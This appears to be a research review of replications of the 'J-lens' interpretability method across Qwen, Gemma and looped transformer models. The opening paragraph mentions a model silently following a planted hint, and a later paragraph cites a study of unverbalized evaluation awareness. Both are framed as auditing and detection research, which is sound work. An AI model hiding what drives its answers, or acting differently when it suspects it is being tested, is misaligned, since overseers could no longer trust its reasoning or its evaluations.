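Nanda expects auditors to get hypotheses from the J-lens rather than confirmation, along with many false positives. A commenter on the review tested this on Qwen2.5-7B by checking whether the lens could detect when the model had followed a planted hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word frequencies. That lead was smaller than the commenter had required in advance, so the lens wasn't clearly better than reading the text. On control inputs with nothing hidden, it scored 0.591, which the commenter counts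 as chance, so it didn't raise false alarms in this test.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also built a J-lens for Qwen3.6-27B from 25 text samples. Nanda reports that the core claims replicated, but the individual results vary:

| Test | Result on Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| Translation and misspelled words | Replicated |
| Word associations | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Swapping a silently chosen item | Weak positive effect |
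| Thinking of a concept on request | Moderate success |
| Similarity between layers | Less distinct blocks, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
| Two-hop questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept |
| Rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The two-hop result matters most because such swaps are the best evidence that J-space holds intermediate steps. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. So the "Frenchness" explanation, which Nanda considers unlikely for Claude, may be right for Qwen on these questions. The failures on rhymes and arithmetic could come from experimental mistakes or from a weaker model.

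The team also made a new observation about Qwen, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases. Several phrases that mean "what does this mean" appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences. Steering the model away from these directions made it less likely to recognise puns and wordplay. If this holds up, some readouts reflect what the model is doing rather than what the text is about. But the prompts were hand-picked, and removing the directions instead of steering against them had little effect.

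### A fuller replication

In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid repeated eleven types of experiment on Qwen3.6-27B, using 1,000 text samples for the lens. They also tested two looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, and Huginn-0125 runs a core of four layers sixteen times.

| Measurement | Claude (original) | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
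|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer band | 38–92% of depth | About 38–75% of depth | A band in every loop | No fixed band |
| Share of activation explained | At most 10% above random, about 25 directions | 4.3%, 50 directions | 21.5%, 50 directions | 10.2%, 50 directions |
| Words from a list in the readout | About 6, if unrelated | 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Swapping a silently chosen item | 88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
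| Swapping the intermediate concept in two-hop questions | 60% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| Swapping countries, months, animals or numbers | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

Wang and Reid used 232 automated checks to recompute the reported numbers from the raw results. They had saved only summary figures for four types of experiment, so the checks on those are weaker.

The swap results for Qwen are fairly close to Claude's. Qwen's 52% is notable because the model answered only 57 of the 90 two-hop questions correctly without intervention. The result doesn't settle Nanda's concern, because that would require a comparison with swapping the answer directly.

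Wang and Reid did not compare the 4.3% with a random control, and it may be worse than chance. With 25 directions the share was about 3.9%, while the best random directions in 4,000 dimensions should reach about 9%. The share may be low because token directions cluster in a small part of the space, whereas random directions spread across all of it. They also did not subtract the average activation before decomposing, so any large component that all activations share would lower the figure. The result therefore supports the claim that J-space is a small part of the activation, but it does not show that J-lens directions rebuild activations better than random ones.

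Wang and Reid compare their word counts with about 25 words in Claude, but the Claude figure is the number of active directions. The count of about six isn't an exact match either, because Wang and Reid's lists consisted of four 20-word blocks. Decomposing the activations instead of ranking tokens roughly doubled the counts for all three models, which supports their view that the counts reflect how much the method can detect, not how much the models hold in memory.

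Two results from Claude failed to replicate on Qwen. Qwen never reported a concept that the researchers had injected, and asking it to think of an absent concept did not make that concept appear in the readout. Wang and Reid argue that the lens can't detect content that isn't affecting the next token. That claim seems too strong, because the lens averages effects over many texts and includes effects on later tokens. In their own data, telling Qwen to focus on a topic put that topic in the top five tokens 38% of the time, compared with 7% in the control.

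### When swaps fail or change too much

*MicroLens* (2026) shows that a swap's success can depend strongly on the layer. In one prompt, the model had to give the opposite of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" produced "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the J-lens showed only formatting tokens at the word's position. From layer 21 on, the swap had no effect because information about the word had already reached later positions. The lens didn't rank "comfortable" in its top five until layer 23, and no swap worked for that word.

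Replacing the whole activation doesn't depend on the lens. When the researchers copied the activation for Japan over the one for Russia at layers up to 21, the model answered "Tokyo" instead of "Moscow". The late limit therefore comes from the model, but the early limit may come from the lens, so a failed swap in an early layer is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

In another test, only the part of the activation outside J-space affected the model's decisions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) swapped the two parts of an activation separately and measured how often the model accepted an item. The model normally accepted 46.7% of items. Swapping the J-space part left the rate at 45–47%, while swapping the remainder reduced it to zero. This held for every number of J-lens directions from 5 to 200. A random change as large as the remainder swap lowered the rate only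 to 35%, so general disruption can't explain the drop to zero. This is the opposite of Anthropic's verbal-report result, in which the remainder had almost no effect. Anthropic had also found tasks that don't depend on J-space, but this one involves a decision rather than just continuing a text.

*JLence* (2026), an informal reproduction on a Mac, tested four Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters. Swapping France for China in the middle layers changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, as in Claude. But in Gemma-2-9b, the same swap also changed the answer about Germany's capital to Beijing, which did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B. Swapping Spanish for French changed both the model's answer about the language and the language it continued in, whereas Claude had continued in Spanish. Removing J-space directions from Gemma-2-9b reduced multi-step reasoning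 by 36%, only slightly more than the 32% from removing random directions.

*JLence* attributes this lack of selectivity to the size of the models. The results for Qwen3.6-27B partly support that explanation. When Wang and Reid removed the ten strongest J-lens directions, Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers, compared with 97% when they removed the directions of ten random tokens. But the methods also differ, since *JLence* used small text samples for some lenses and a fixed set of directions for the Gemma test, while Wang and Reid chose new directions for each activation.

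### Early layers through a modified lens

Anthropic left open whether the first third of the model lacks nameable content or has content the J-lens can't read. *R-lens*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives evidence for the second. In the backward pass, the R-lens treats the normalisation factor as a constant, simplifies the slope of the activation function, and divides the signal evenly between a neuron's gate and its up value. These changes are meant to stop errors from accumulating over many layers.

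For the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. On the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens directions for the intermediate concepts in 30 two-hop questions lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens directions, so the early readouts aren't just plausible words. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models when the directions were removed from only the first half of the layers.

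These findings weaken the claim that nameable concepts first appear about a third of the way through a model. They don't show that the workspace starts earlier, because the examples are mostly facts about the current word, and Anthropic's definition of the workspace also requires content that persists across tokens.

The upper boundary also varies between models. Wang and Reid's main band in Qwen3.6-27B ends at about 75% of depth, although some unspoken concepts remain in later layers. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies Claude's range to another model. Reusing the range prevents the researchers from choosing layers that favour their result, but it may not fit that model.

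### Size, training and transfer between models

In *J-space, open models*, Elie describes six experiments, including ones on training, transfer, model size and mixture-of-experts models. Elie, who isn't an expert in the field, had an AI agent suggest some of the experiments, run them almost autonomously and write most of the article. The project recomputed every published number from its result files, which catches reporting errors but not flaws in the experiments.

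One experiment measured how long a small change to an activation keeps affecting the output. In six models, at most a quarter of the immediate effect carried over to the next token. The effect of changes in the middle layers then kept fading in 4,096-token texts, although in 128-token texts it had seemed to level off, as one might expect if these layers maintain concepts across tokens. Changes in early layers faded more slowly than changes in the middle ones, so a lasting effect isn't unique to the workspace. The share that reached the next token dropped sharply at 60–70% of depth, well before the workspace's upper boundary in Claude.

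Elie also found that the directions for 4,096 common tokens have an effective dimension of only 200 to 600 in the middle layers, which may explain why J-lens directions reconstructed so little of Qwen's activations.

Model size affects how well the lenses work. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the J-lens was better in the 7-billion-parameter one. The R-lens had no advantage over the J-lens in the smallest models, and its largest advantage was in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 284 billion parameters. Nanda's team tried the J-lens on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a mixture-of-experts model with 397 billion parameters. With only four text samples it performed reasonably, but they didn't check the results carefully. According to Neuronpedia's *Jacobian lens*, a public tool for trying the method, it is easy to make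 swaps too strong in smaller models. Likewise, doubling the swap strength in Ouro cut the success rate from 38% to 7%, whereas in Claude it had raised the rate.

The evidence on training mostly concerns finetuning. Wang and Reid repeated their tests on a version of Ouro finetuned for reasoning. Most results changed by only a few points, but the response to inputs halfway between two meanings became much sharper. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* provides lens data for checkpoints from pretraining onward, which researchers can use to study how the structure develops.

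Different models partly agree on how tokens relate to each other. In Elie's experiments, two lenses for the same model scored about 0.997 on a scale where 1 means identical relationships, and two different models scored 0.5 to 0.7 at matching depths. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* found that language and vision models approximately agree after a rotation, and extended this result to video models. Researchers would therefore have to find the rotation before using one model's direction for "red" in another.

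### The dispute over the name

The name "J-space" has caused confusion. It sounds like a region of the model that researchers could separate from the rest. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) calls J-space a subspace, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a range of layers. Critics object to the name because J-space isn't a linear subspace. Defenders correctly reply that mathematicians also use "space" for sets that aren't vector spaces.

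Some critics argue that Anthropic found a good way to identify useful directions, not two separate channels for conscious-like and automatic processing. On this view, a swap may fail because the model stores the concept along directions that don't match single tokens, or because it has another copy of the concept. Anthropic's strongest reply is that changing the activity outside the J-space had little effect when the researchers held the J-space part fixed. However, the acceptance experiment shows that activity outside the J-space can sometimes control the output.

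### What the neuroscientists make of it

Anthropic also received a commentary from Stanislas Dehaene, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of global workspace theory, and Lionel Naccache. According to the summary in *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, they see strong evidence that J-space makes information available for flexible use, and early signs that models monitor their own knowledge and errors. But they note that J-space consists of directions in shared units, whereas the brain's workspace has dedicated neurons with long-range connections. A language model can also access earlier tokens, which makes its capacity hard to compare with human working memory.

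Another difference is that the brain can sustain activity through feedback loops, while Claude runs each layer once per token. Wang and Reid's looped models partly test whether this matters. In Huginn, a concept that appeared in the second or third pass stayed readable through all sixteen. But Huginn receives the encoded input again on every pass, and it was recomputing the concept from that input rather than holding it in memory. When the researchers replaced the input partway through, the old answer faded within about two passes and the model gave the answer to the new input.
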